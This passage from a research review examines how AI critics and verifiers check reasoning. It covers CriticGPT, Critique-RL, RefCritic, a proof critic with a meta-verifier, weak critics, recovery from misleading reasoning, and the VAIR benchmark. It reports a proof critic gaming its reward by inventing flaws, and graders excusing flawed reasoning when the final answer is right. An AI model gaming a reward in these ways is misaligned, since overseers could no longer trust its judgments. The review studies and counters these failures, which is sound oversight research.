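
When human reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or edit them, they caught about as many problems as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

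Another experiment had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique marked "flawless" answers down about as severely in only 6% of cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the 24% seems to cover only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, and a critique can also persuade a rater to mark an answer down more than it deserves.

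In the second experiment, people had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the model made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find correct ones but used only one critique per solution, and the critic failed to spot the bugs.

### When the solver's success is the only reward

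Paying people to plant bugs and rank critiques is expensive. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human ranking with the solver's results. The solver answers a mathematics question, the critic comments on the finished solution, and the solver writes a revised one. A program checks both answers. The solver doesn't change during training, so the critic can raise its reward only by changing what it writes.

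Let a₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let a₂ be the same for the revised answer. The team first tried three rewards:

- a₂, the correctness of the revised answer
- a₂ − a₁, the improvement
- 1 if the solver corrects a wrong answer, 0.2 if it keeps a right one, and 0 if it ends up wrong

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. The solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it didn't become much better at correcting wrong answers. These two rewards should fail in the same way because a₁ is already fixed when the critic starts writing, so subtracting it changes the size of the reward but not which critiques score higher. The third reward made the critic too aggressive. The solver corrected more wrong answers but was still prone to changing right ones to wrong ones. Under all three rewards, the critic became better at judging either right or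 wrong solutions and worse at judging the other kind.

This problem arises because the critic's verdict affects its reward only through what the solver does next. Suppose the pencil solution ends at $50. a₂ is 0 if the critic correctly objects but the solver fails to find the mistake, and also if the critic wrongly approves the solution and the solver leaves it alone. If the first answer is $54 and the solver ignores a false alarm, the critic gets the same reward as if it had approved. In these cases, the critic can't learn from the reward to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

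The rewards can even favor a verdict that the critic has reason to think is false. Let P be the chance that the first answer is wrong. After an objection, the solver corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. Assume that it keeps its answer when the critic approves. Under the first reward, objecting pays if

P·f > (1 − P)·b

and under the third it pays if

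P·f > 0.2·(1 − P)·b

For example, if f = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the first reward favors objecting only when P is above 0.6, so the critic should approve an answer that has a 55% chance of being wrong. The third reward favors objecting whenever P is above about 0.23, so the critic should object to an answer that has a 70% chance of being right.

### Two stages, two rewards

Critique-RL therefore rewards the verdict directly. In Stage I, the critic gets 1 if its verdict on the solution matches the answer check and 0 otherwise:

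r_verdict = [1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0]

In Stage II, training adds the solver's success:

R = a₂ + β₁·r_verdict − β₂·D

D measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved from those of the Stage I critic, and this term discourages the critic from losing what it learned in Stage I. Stage I has a similar penalty for moving away from the starting model. The critic also judges every step of the solution, but the reward uses only its overall verdict.

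The table shows results with a 7-billion-parameter solver and critic. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic based only on the solver's answers. The last two tests were not part of training. TheoremQA questions require applying theorems in mathematics, engineering, physics and finance.

| Test | Solver alone | With CTRL critic | With Critique-RL critic | Verdict accuracy, CTRL → Critique-RL |
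|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 71.4% → 85.2% |
| Grade school | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 83.4% → 90.4% |
| AQuA (multiple choice) | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% → 78.1% |
| SVAMP, unseen | 80.3% | 85.1% | 89.7% | not reported |
| TheoremQA, unseen | 19.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% | not reported |

The paper reports gains over a solver with no critic of 9.02 points on the training subjects and an average of 5.70 on unseen tasks. The gain on unseen tasks comes largely from SVAMP, whose problems closely resemble the grade-school problems in the training data. On TheoremQA, the harder test of transfer, the critic added 2.0 points and beat CTRL by only 0.3.

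A second TheoremQA experiment used a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model as the solver. With the Critique-RL critic, the solver's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.4%, but most of the improvement probably came from giving the solver another attempt. With a critic trained only by imitation, accuracy rose to 29.8%, even though that critic's verdicts were right just 24.4% of the time and approving every answer would have been right 21.6% of the time. The Critique-RL critic's verdicts were 51.1% accurate, which Xi and colleagues present as double the baselines, but always answering "wrong" would have been 78.4% accurate.

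In tests with a smaller model on MATH, the reward for verdicts mattered somewhat more than having two stages. Skipping Stage I lowered the solver's revised accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6% and verdict accuracy from 82.8% to 79.7%. Keeping Stage I but removing the verdict reward and the penalty from Stage II lowered them to 47.3% and 77.7%.

### Good verdicts with poor advice

A critic can also fail in the opposite way. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model criticize finished mathematical solutions. They kept about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts and trained two 14-billion-parameter models to imitate them. They then tested these critics on solutions to AIME25 problems.

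| Solver (accuracy alone) | Critic | Verdict accuracy | Solver's accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (14.4%) | Untrained | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| | Trained by imitation | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B (49.2%) | Untrained | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| | Trained by imitation | 78.9% | 51.4% |

Imitation improved the critic's verdicts but hardly helped the solver. The verdicts on Qwen's solutions are less impressive than they look. Qwen fails 86% of these problems, so if the test solutions were typical, a critic that rejected all of them would have scored about 86%. The DeepSeek result is stronger evidence because about half of that solver's answers are right.

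When Tang and colleagues read the critiques, they found correct verdicts based on faulty or superficial reasoning. The advice often pointed out where the error was without saying how to fix it. This isn't very surprising, since they had selected the training examples for correct verdicts without testing whether the advice worked.

Their solution, RefCritic, has a reward with two parts:

R = R_verdict + λ·R_refine

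R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_refine is the share of eight revised solutions that reach the right answer, but it counts only if the first solution was wrong and the critic said so. With λ = 1, a critic that correctly rejects the $50 solution gets 1.375 if three of the eight revisions reach $54. If it approves the solution, it gets 0, even if the solver would have corrected the mistake. Unlike the rewards that failed in Critique-RL, this one never gives a false verdict the same reward as a true one.

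Training used λ = 0 for the first 600 steps, because sampling revisions takes a lot of compute, and λ = 1 for the next 300. With the Qwen solver, accuracy on AIME25 after revision rose from 15.0% with the imitation critic to 18.5% after the first phase and 21.2% after the second. The critic's advice improved in the first phase even though the reward did not measure it, perhaps because the critic had to examine solutions more thoroughly to judge them correctly. Over both phases, its critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500.

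The separate reward for advice had a smaller effect. When the team spent the last 300 steps on verdicts alone, accuracy on AIME25 reached 19.6% instead of 21.2%, and the gaps on two other sets were 1.3 and 2.1 points. With the DeepSeek solver, the second phase raised AIME25 accuracy from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered accuracy on the other two sets.

A critic can also improve revisions without explaining the error. It could work out that the answer is $54 and pass that on. Tang and colleagues filtered the imitation data to remove critiques that risked giving away solutions, but the later reward doesn't penalize giving them away.

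ProcessBench is a more direct test because the checker has to locate the first error. RefCritic was trained without step labels, but its ProcessBench score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 with Qwen and from 68.8 to 77.1 with DeepSeek. Another model read each critique and extracted the step identified as wrong.

Tang and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained critics on programming and science. With the stronger solver, revision raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 51.0% to 54.1%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it raised accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%. Using the critic to discard answers it judged wrong before taking a majority vote helped more, raising GPQA accuracy from 61.6% to 65.1%.

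### Checking the critic

With proofs, there is often no final answer to show whether a revision helped. As mentioned earlier, the proof critic that Shao and colleagues trained at DeepSeek could earn full marks with invented flaws. The critic reads a finished proof, describes any problems and gives a score s′ of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Its original reward, for output in the right format, was

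R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s is a human expert's score. To close the loophole, the team trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, which reads the problem, the proof and the critique. It assesses whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Experts rated a set of critiques to provide its training labels. The critic's reward then became

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

Suppose an expert gives a proof 0.5 because it skips a case. A critic that also gives 0.5 but blames a correct step would previously have received a reward of 1. Now it receives 0 if the meta-verifier rates its critique 0.

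After this training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the critic's scores. But the critic had been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier, so a comparison by human experts would be more convincing. The meta-verifier also mainly checks that reported flaws are real. The critic loses reward for overlooking a flaw only when this makes its score wrong.

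The meta-verifier was trained on expert scores in the same way as the original critic, so it could invent problems in the critiques it checks. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. This is plausible for a claim like "step 3 subtracts wrongly", which someone can check without reading the whole solution. It is less convincing for a claim that the proof omits a case, since confirming the omission may take much of the same work as finding it.

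The critic then supplies the reward for training a solver. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the solver had tended to call its work correct even when the critic easily found flaws. The team therefore rewarded both the proof and the self-assessment:

R = 0.76·(proof score) + 0.24·R_score·R_meta

A solver that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and accurately explains why, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the solver gets the highest reward by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

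As the solver improved, its errors became harder for human annotators to find. In the last two rounds of training, a program replaced the annotators. It collected many critiques of each proof and had the meta-verifier check the ones that reported problems. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no critique contained a confirmed flaw, the proof got a score of 1. The program discarded the uncertain cases or sent them to experts.

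Repeated checking works well against flaws that are merely hard to notice. If each critique independently had a 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one of 64 would find it 99.9% of the time. But the critiques all come from the same model. If it can't identify why a step fails, all 64 may miss the flaw, and the program will then label the proof correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

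The final system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, rather than the system itself, graded these proofs. However, the results come from a strong solver that could produce 64 proofs at a time, criticize each one 64 times and revise for up to 16 rounds. They show that the critic is good enough to guide such a search, but they don't measure how often it catches an error in someone else's proof.

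### Weak critics and strong solvers

Critics will be most useful for oversight if they can help with work they could not do themselves. Xi and colleagues paired their 7-billion-parameter critic with a 72-billion-parameter solver and found small gains, from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that a weak critic can help a strong model without solving the problem or judging the answer, for example by suggesting that the strong model check a boundary case. The strong model writes a finished answer, the weak one criticizes it, and the strong one revises it. They tested this on GPQA Diamond (a hard subset of GPQA), IFEval (which measures instruction following) and 60 AIME problems.

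With one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, and from 71.7% to 75.0% on AIME. The AIME gain amounts to two problems. The paper emphasizes results with 16 attempts, where a question counts as solved if any final answer is right. But an attempt with a critic requires two answers from the strong model, so a fairer comparison gives the critic half as many attempts:

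| Test | Strong model alone, 16 answers | With weak critic, 8 attempts (16 answers) | With weak critic, 16 attempts (32 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.8% | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 77.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 86.7% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The benefit is still clear on IFEval and modest on GPQA Diamond, but disappears on AIME.

To see when criticism misleads, Jin and colleagues selected one critique per question and reused it for every attempt. The "best" critique had led the solver from a wrong answer to a right one, and the "worst" had done the reverse. With four attempts on GPQA Diamond, the solver got 74.7% with no critique, 80.3% with the best and 68.2% with the worst. A randomly chosen critique gave 72.2%, also worse than none. Reusing a critique probably makes the attempts more alike, which lowers this score even if the critique is harmless, but that can't explain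 the gap between best and worst.

This harm is most likely when the solver is right and the critic's mistake sounds reasonable. If the solver correctly gets $54 and the critic gives a quarter of 240 as 80, a solver that relies on the critic may change its answer. With 16 attempts, one such failure barely affects the score because another attempt can still succeed, but it matters much more to someone who asks only once.

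On IFEval, by contrast, even the worst critiques led to a score of 88.0% with 16 attempts, compared with 77.8% for the strong model alone. Much of the benefit may come from the chance to reread the instructions and try again. The paper doesn't test revision without a critique, so it can't separate this effect from the effect of good advice.

Jin and colleagues then used the critiques to train the strong model, a method they call on-policy critique distillation. They keep a critique if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The weak model thus doesn't provide the correctness labels, but something else must. The strong model then rereads its original answer with the critique in view, and training pushes its ordinary predictions toward those it makes with this help. For one answer, the loss is

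L = Σₜ KL( p(next token | question, answer so far) ‖ p(next token | question, critique, answer so far) )

where KL measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. After "240 − 60 =", for example, a model that has read "step 3 subtracts wrongly" should give less probability to 160. Training teaches it to do the same without the critique.

On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed there until the end. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell back to 39.3% by the last epoch. This is weak evidence of lasting improvement. The paper reports the peaks, which overstate the accuracy someone would get without using a test set to decide when to stop training. In both cases, the training improved the solver but not the critic.

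### If the solution stopped halfway

All five studies gave their critics finished answers, so they provide no direct evidence about criticizing unfinished ones. Cutting the answers short would affect the studies' methods in different ways.

CriticGPT's training would need the least change. A contractor could plant a bug in the first half of a program and delete the second half. But the critic would have to learn not to flag missing parts. For example, "This function never closes the file" is a useful comment on a finished program, but a false alarm if the solver was about to write that line.

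Critique-RL and RefCritic get their verdict labels from the final answer, which a prefix doesn't have. Rollouts could supply the labels instead, but they would mark the faulty step 3 as acceptable whenever the solver tends to recover from it. Labels for the first error would be more accurate but more expensive. The reward for advice could still be used, since a program can check the solver's final answer after it reads the critique. But the solver might have reached $54 anyway, so measuring the effect of the advice would require comparing continuations with and without it.

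These critics would also be unable to check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Researchers could measure how much RefCritic relies on such comparisons by truncating each flawed ProcessBench solution just after its first error, truncating the sound ones at similar points, and rerunning the test.

The DeepSeek critic would fail for a different reason. Its instructions are to give 0 to any proof with severe omissions, so a flawless first half of a proof could get the same score as nonsense. The meta-verifier would not correct this, because the omission the critic reports is real. Both models would need new instructions and new expert labels for judging whether everything so far is correct.

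Jin and colleagues want weak critics to give general advice, such as checking a boundary case. This kind of criticism depends least on seeing the end of the solution, because a solver can use it at any point in its work. But if the same advice would suit almost any answer, an improvement after reading it doesn't show that the critic found a mistake in the answer it was given.

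## Continuing from another model's partial reasoning

Researchers can put one model's unfinished work into another model's reasoning trace and let the second model continue from there, instead of asking it for a critique. The second model gives no verdict, so researchers have to infer from its behavior whether it noticed a mistake.

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) built two tests of this kind and ran them on open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether models trained to reason alone could share a reasoning trace, so that a large model could correct a small one partway through, or an overseer could steer a model away from something unsafe.

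### Recoverability and guidability

Recoverability is a model's ability to get back on track after misleading text. The test has four steps:

1. Take a question that the model answers correctly by itself, and cut its trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, at the end of a sentence.
2. Have the same model start on a different question, and keep the first 20% of that trace.
3. Append this second text to the first, after the words "Wait. Let me think".
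4. Let the model continue, and check its answer to the original question.

For the pencil problem, the combined trace might read: "12 × 20 = 240, so there are 240 pencils. Wait. Let me think. The train covers 60 miles in the first hour." If the model continues from the inserted text, it will answer the train problem instead of the pencil problem. Li and Goyal chose this design because following the inserted text leads to a wrong answer, so nobody has to check that the text is misleading.

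This design makes the test less informative about error detection, because a model can notice that the text is about the wrong question without checking the calculations about the train, which may all be right. The text also comes from the model itself, not another model. That seems to matter little, since most scores changed by only a few points when Li and Goyal took the distracting text from five other models.

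Guidability is a model's ability to use correct but incomplete work on a problem it can't reliably solve alone. The test uses problems that the model solved at most once in eight attempts. A stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) supplies the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its reasoning trace. The weaker model's reasoning starts with this text, because any earlier steps of its own might already contain a mistake.

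### Strong solvers did not recover better

The table shows mathematics results for eight of the 15 models. Solo accuracy is an average over five benchmarks. The other columns show how often each model recovered on 200 questions that each of the 15 models had solved in all eight of its attempts.

| Model | Solo accuracy | Recovery, average | Distraction at the very start | Same, after the model's opening paragraph |
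|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 58.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 75.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 55.0% |

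The best solver, AM-Thinking-32B, had the second-worst recovery rate, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered. Recovery rates averaged 74.9% in mathematics and 59.1% in coding.

Solo accuracy is a poor guide to recovery in Li and Goyal's results. The correlation between the two, calculated from their scores, is about −0.2 for the 15 models tested in mathematics and −0.4 for the 14 tested on coding. With so few models, neither is clearly different from zero, so the scores don't show that better solvers recover worse, although Li and Goyal describe stronger models as "often more fragile".

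Models had the most trouble when the distraction came at the start, before they had written anything. Models usually begin by restating the question, so Li and Goyal repeated the test with the model's opening paragraph left in place. Average recovery rose for 12 of the 15 models. A restated question gives no information about whether later steps are valid, so many of the earlier failures probably happened because the model lost track of the question, rather than because it couldn't recognize a bad step.

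### Correct help that goes unused

Ten models had enough unsolved mathematics problems for the guidability test. On problems too hard for all ten, they succeeded 3.0% to 9.2% of the time with guidance. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts has a success rate of 12.5% without help, so these scores may reflect little benefit from the guidance. Even with 80% of the stronger model's trace, the best result was 14.2%.

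Scores were higher on each model's own set of hard problems, at 19.7% to 35.0%, but on average 18.6% of the guiding texts contained the answer. When R1-Qwen-1.5B received 80% of the guide's trace, 46.2% of the texts contained the answer but the model solved only 43.0% of the problems, so it got at least some problems wrong even though the text included the right answer.

Guidability in coding looked better, with scores of up to 47.3% on the shared problems. To see how much of this came from further reasoning, Li and Goyal made the models answer immediately after the guiding text. This lowered the average score on each model's own problem set by 0.3 to 14.3 points. For three of the seven models, the drop was less than one point, so further reasoning added almost nothing.

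Models may also reject a complete, correct solution. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted the correct reasoning and answer at different points in traces on 2024 AIME problems. The models often doubted or discarded the solution. In one case, a model accepted the right answer nearly 3,000 tokens later, and only because it supposedly had little time left. The paper is preliminary and gives examples rather than an overall rejection rate. But a checker that did this would raise false alarms on correct work, even if it was good at finding mistakes.

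### What training changed

The 15 models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why some recover better. Li and Goyal therefore trained small Qwen2.5 models, varying one factor at a time and using only mathematics.

Li and Goyal first varied the teacher. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's written solutions. Students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned only from correct solutions by AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. They reached similar accuracy and guidability with all three teachers, but the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered significantly less often after the first 300 training steps. A student can evidently pick up a teacher's weakness even from solutions with correct answers. Li and Goyal think the teacher's style of reasoning is the cause, but they did not test which features of the style matter.

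Next, they applied reinforcement learning to the students of AM-Thinking-32B, starting from a point where further imitation no longer helped. Recovery rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, which closed the gap with the other students. Accuracy rose by 5.4 to 7.6 points and guidability by 8.3 to 8.7. They suggest that imitation shows a model only successful solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning the model also makes mistakes and is rewarded if it recovers from them. This explanation is plausible but untested. Reinforcement learning also doesn't guarantee good recovery, since AM-Thinking-32B had gone through it too.

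The third comparison was about data filtering. LIMO-32B, the worst model at recovering in mathematics, had trained on just 817 carefully selected examples. Li and Goyal trained 3-billion-parameter models on two small, selective datasets and two of more than 8,000 examples. The small datasets did not always lead to poor recovery, but versions of the same model saved at different points in training could have similar accuracy and very different recovery rates. Recovery was much steadier with the larger datasets. Without a random sample of 800 examples for comparison, it is unclear whether the small datasets' size or their selectivity caused the instability.

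### Noticing and recovering are separate skills

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the two skills separately. They first showed distilled DeepSeek models a question and a piece of reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning was helpful. Then they inserted the same reasoning into the models' own traces. The larger models identified reasoning about an unrelated question almost perfectly, but they often followed it once it was in their trace, and their accuracy dropped sharply.

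The team read 30 successes and 30 failures by the largest model (70 billion parameters) in tests with short irrelevant insertions. A recovery score would count all 30 successes equally. In 16 of them, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it recovered only when writing its final response, by starting again from the question, and in five it got the right answer by chance.

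In 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped at least once to reconsider but stayed within the wrong line of reasoning. In the train example, it might recheck the train's speed without noticing that the question was about pencils. A phrase like "Wait, let me check" is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the main mistake.

Models were, however, poor at identifying wrong solutions to the right question, much worse than their accuracy at solving the same questions from scratch would suggest. Of the team's tests, this one is the closest to ordinary error detection, and here the models lacked the first skill as well as the second.

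Recovery looks much better in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026). They disrupted nine models' correct traces in seven ways, such as adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Most models nearly always recovered, and larger ones generally did better. Six of the seven disruptions affected only the latest step, which left most of the model's own work intact, including its restatement of the question. Li and Goyal inserted a fifth of a trace, sometimes with nothing before it. The two studies are compatible if models cope well with a disruption to one step but poorly with a long stretch of misleading text.

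Von Recum and colleagues also counted expressions of doubt, which normally appeared in about 15% of sentences and became more common just after a disruption. But models sometimes doubted correct steps. One responded to a correct step from another model with "Wait, actually, that's correct". Such doubt can begin as a reaction to unfamiliar text and lead the model to check the step, whether or not it contains an error.

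The seventh disruption paraphrased the whole trace so far. The content stayed the same, but expressions of doubt became about half as common as normal, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other disruption. This may be why students of different teachers recovered differently, although neither study tested the connection.

In another experiment, a second model took over after the disruption. QwQ-32B succeeded on about 97% of problems when it continued a 1.5-billion-parameter model's trace. The small model succeeded on about 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's trace, barely more than on its own traces. The ability of the continuing model evidently matters far more than which model wrote the beginning. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports that continuation works better within a model family than across families, but in one of its striking failures a 1-billion-parameter model continued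 a 70-billion-parameter model's work, so model size may explain part of the difference.

A model can also reach the right answer without correcting the trace. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors and found that models often gave the right final answer after reasoning that was still corrupted. They may have detected the error without writing this down, or bypassed it. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) asked models to report whether someone had altered the first half of their reasoning. They did only modestly better than chance, and the difference was often not statistically significant. An alteration need not be an error, and the paper suggests that models may also struggle to follow such instructions while reasoning. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a right answer as proof that the model detected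 the error.

### Training on failed beginnings

In 2026, researchers began to train models directly to recover from wrong partial reasoning. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, started with problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost always solved. The model learns little from such problems, because at 95% accuracy, 16 attempts contain fewer than one failure on average. The team cut off a rare wrong solution at the point where the model's chance of still reaching the right answer was about 50%, and trained the model to continue from there. This gives about eight failures in 16 attempts.

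Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems. To test recovery, the team gave the model the first 30% of either a wrong or a correct solution to each of 131 problems:

| Model | No prefix | Prefix of a wrong solution | Prefix of a correct solution | Difference between prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% | 32.0 points |
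| Ordinary training on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% | 36.0 points |
| Training on failed beginnings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% | 18.6 points |

The model's success after a correct prefix fell by almost five points. If it had simply become better at telling good work from bad, it should have recovered more often from wrong solutions and used correct ones at least as well as before. It seems to have learned, at least in part, to rely less on any prefix, which makes sense because every prefix in its training came from a failed solution.

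*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) does the reverse, training models to continue correct partial solutions to hard problems. Mixing correct and flawed prefixes would train a checker better, because the model could not succeed by always trusting the prefix or always distrusting it.

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) rewards a model for reaching the right answer after misleading text, but argues that this reward is usually not enough by itself if the model hardly ever does so.

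The results therefore depend heavily on where researchers cut a failed trace. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at 2026 AIME problems, cut each at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the traces it presents, the success rate was high from early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. The drop shows where the model stops being able to recover, which can be well after the first error.

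## Right answers that hide bad reasoning

A solution can reach the right answer despite a faulty step, by luck or because the solver recovers. A checker that can solve the problem itself may approve such a solution because the answers match, without testing the reasoning. This tendency is called answer confirmation bias.

Estimates of how common such solutions are depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the right answers from three small models. Language-model judges scored each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and a solution counted as flawed if its average was below 0.8. One wrong step is therefore enough for a four-step solution to count as flawed, but not a ten-step one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found hardly any mismatch between answers and reasoning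 on 500 MATH problems. Its judge was also a language model, so it could have missed flaws because the answers were right.

### Four ways to spoil the reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models can judge an argument when the final answer doesn't reveal whether the reasoning is sound. They introduced one of four types of flaw into sound solutions to mathematics problems and kept the right answer. The resulting dataset, VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning"), has 1,001 items. The table shows what each flaw might look like in the pencil problem, where the right answer is $54.

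| Flaw | Items | In the pencil problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | The question omits the number of boxes, but the solution still starts from 12 |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | The solution adds $18 and $36 first and works out both amounts afterwards |
| Missing step | 228 | The solution skips "240 − 60 = 180" and uses 180 without explanation |
| Circular argument | 256 | "The shop takes in $54, since only $54 is consistent with its sales" |

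One real item is about a 60-mile bike trip. Henry stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then concludes that he rode 25 miles without ever subtracting the 15. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the solution did not mention the 15 miles, but gave it full marks on the assumption that the student had used the number "internally".

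The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and Sun and colleagues counted a flaw as detected if the grade was below 3. They also built two control sets. One contains the original sound solutions, which should get a 3, and would expose a grader that marks every solution down. The other contains solutions with bad reasoning and a wrong answer, and would expose a grader that gives every solution a 3. A grader that only compared final answers with the correct ones would get perfect scores on both control sets and zero on VAIR.

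The wrong-answer control differs from VAIR in more than its final answers. A Gemini model wrote its solutions with mistakes such as arithmetic slips, wrong formulas and misread questions, rather than the four flaws in VAIR. Models could therefore score lower on VAIR because the answers are right or because the flaws are different. Sun and colleagues ruled out writing style as the cause. When they had Gemini imitate the style of the original solutions, five models still detected between 89% and 99.6% of the bad ones.

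### Models and people as graders

Nine reasoning models took the test, and so did 195 American adults, who received the same grading instructions.

| | Nine models | 195 people |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Sound solutions accepted | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Flaws detected, wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Flaws detected, right answer (VAIR) | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

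Of the nine models, OpenAI's o1 had the lowest VAIR score, at 25.2%, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest, at 83.4%. GPT-5 scored 51.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9%. The models caught most circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did badly on missing steps. People also detected only about half of the missing steps.

Sun and colleagues emphasize the gap between solving and grading, which is 6.3 points for people and much larger for most models. The comparison favors people in some ways. People graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones, on which they did worse. People also rejected 16.9% of the sound solutions, and a grader who rejects solutions more readily will catch more flaws. Averaging the scores for accepting sound solutions and detecting VAIR flaws gives 78.8% for people, at least 87% for Fable 5 and at most about 74% for GPT-5.

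The gap also makes good solvers look worse. Fable 5 detected more flaws than people did, but its gap is at least 11 points because it can solve nearly every problem.

### Is a skipped step a flaw?

A teacher might well accept the solution about Henry's bike trip. The only sensible way to get from 40 to 25 is to subtract 15, and readers often fill in small steps like this. Putting the steps in an odd order can also be a matter of presentation if all the calculations are there. A model that gives full marks to such solutions may be applying a more relaxed standard than Sun and colleagues do.

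This objection mostly fails for shuffled steps, because the grading instructions include six graded examples, and one is a correct solution that gets 1 out of 3 because its steps are out of order. GPT-5.4 still gave a 3 to a scrambled solution, commenting that the order was "not ideal" but that there was no real logical flaw. The model did not apply the standard it was given, even if that standard is open to disagreement. Another of the graded examples covers invented premises, so those cases are also clear.

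None of the examples shows a missing step. The instructions tell graders to look for "logical gaps" and list "logical leaps" among the faults that earn a 1, but they don't define how large a leap has to be. Sun and colleagues tested open models with a stricter prompt, which requires any solution with a gap or leap to be graded incorrect, even if its answer is right. Three of these models still detected only 14% to 41% of the missing steps, so vague instructions can't fully explain the failures.

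Formal logic leaves less room for differences in style. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that draws a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but language-model judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves. A human reader might do the same, but a checker that fills in missing rules can't reliably confirm that a proof is complete.

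The objection matters most for the best models. Fable 5 approved only about 166 of the 1,001 VAIR solutions, so the 228 with missing steps could in principle account for all of its failures. GPT-5 approved about 484, so even if it approved all 228 with missing steps, it must also have approved about a third of the others.

### Does the right answer mislead the grader?

To find out why grader models approve flawed solutions, Sun and colleagues first had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the graders' reasoning traces. Graders often solved the problem themselves and then either overlooked the flaw or made excuses for it. The excuses largely disappeared when the solution's final answer was wrong.

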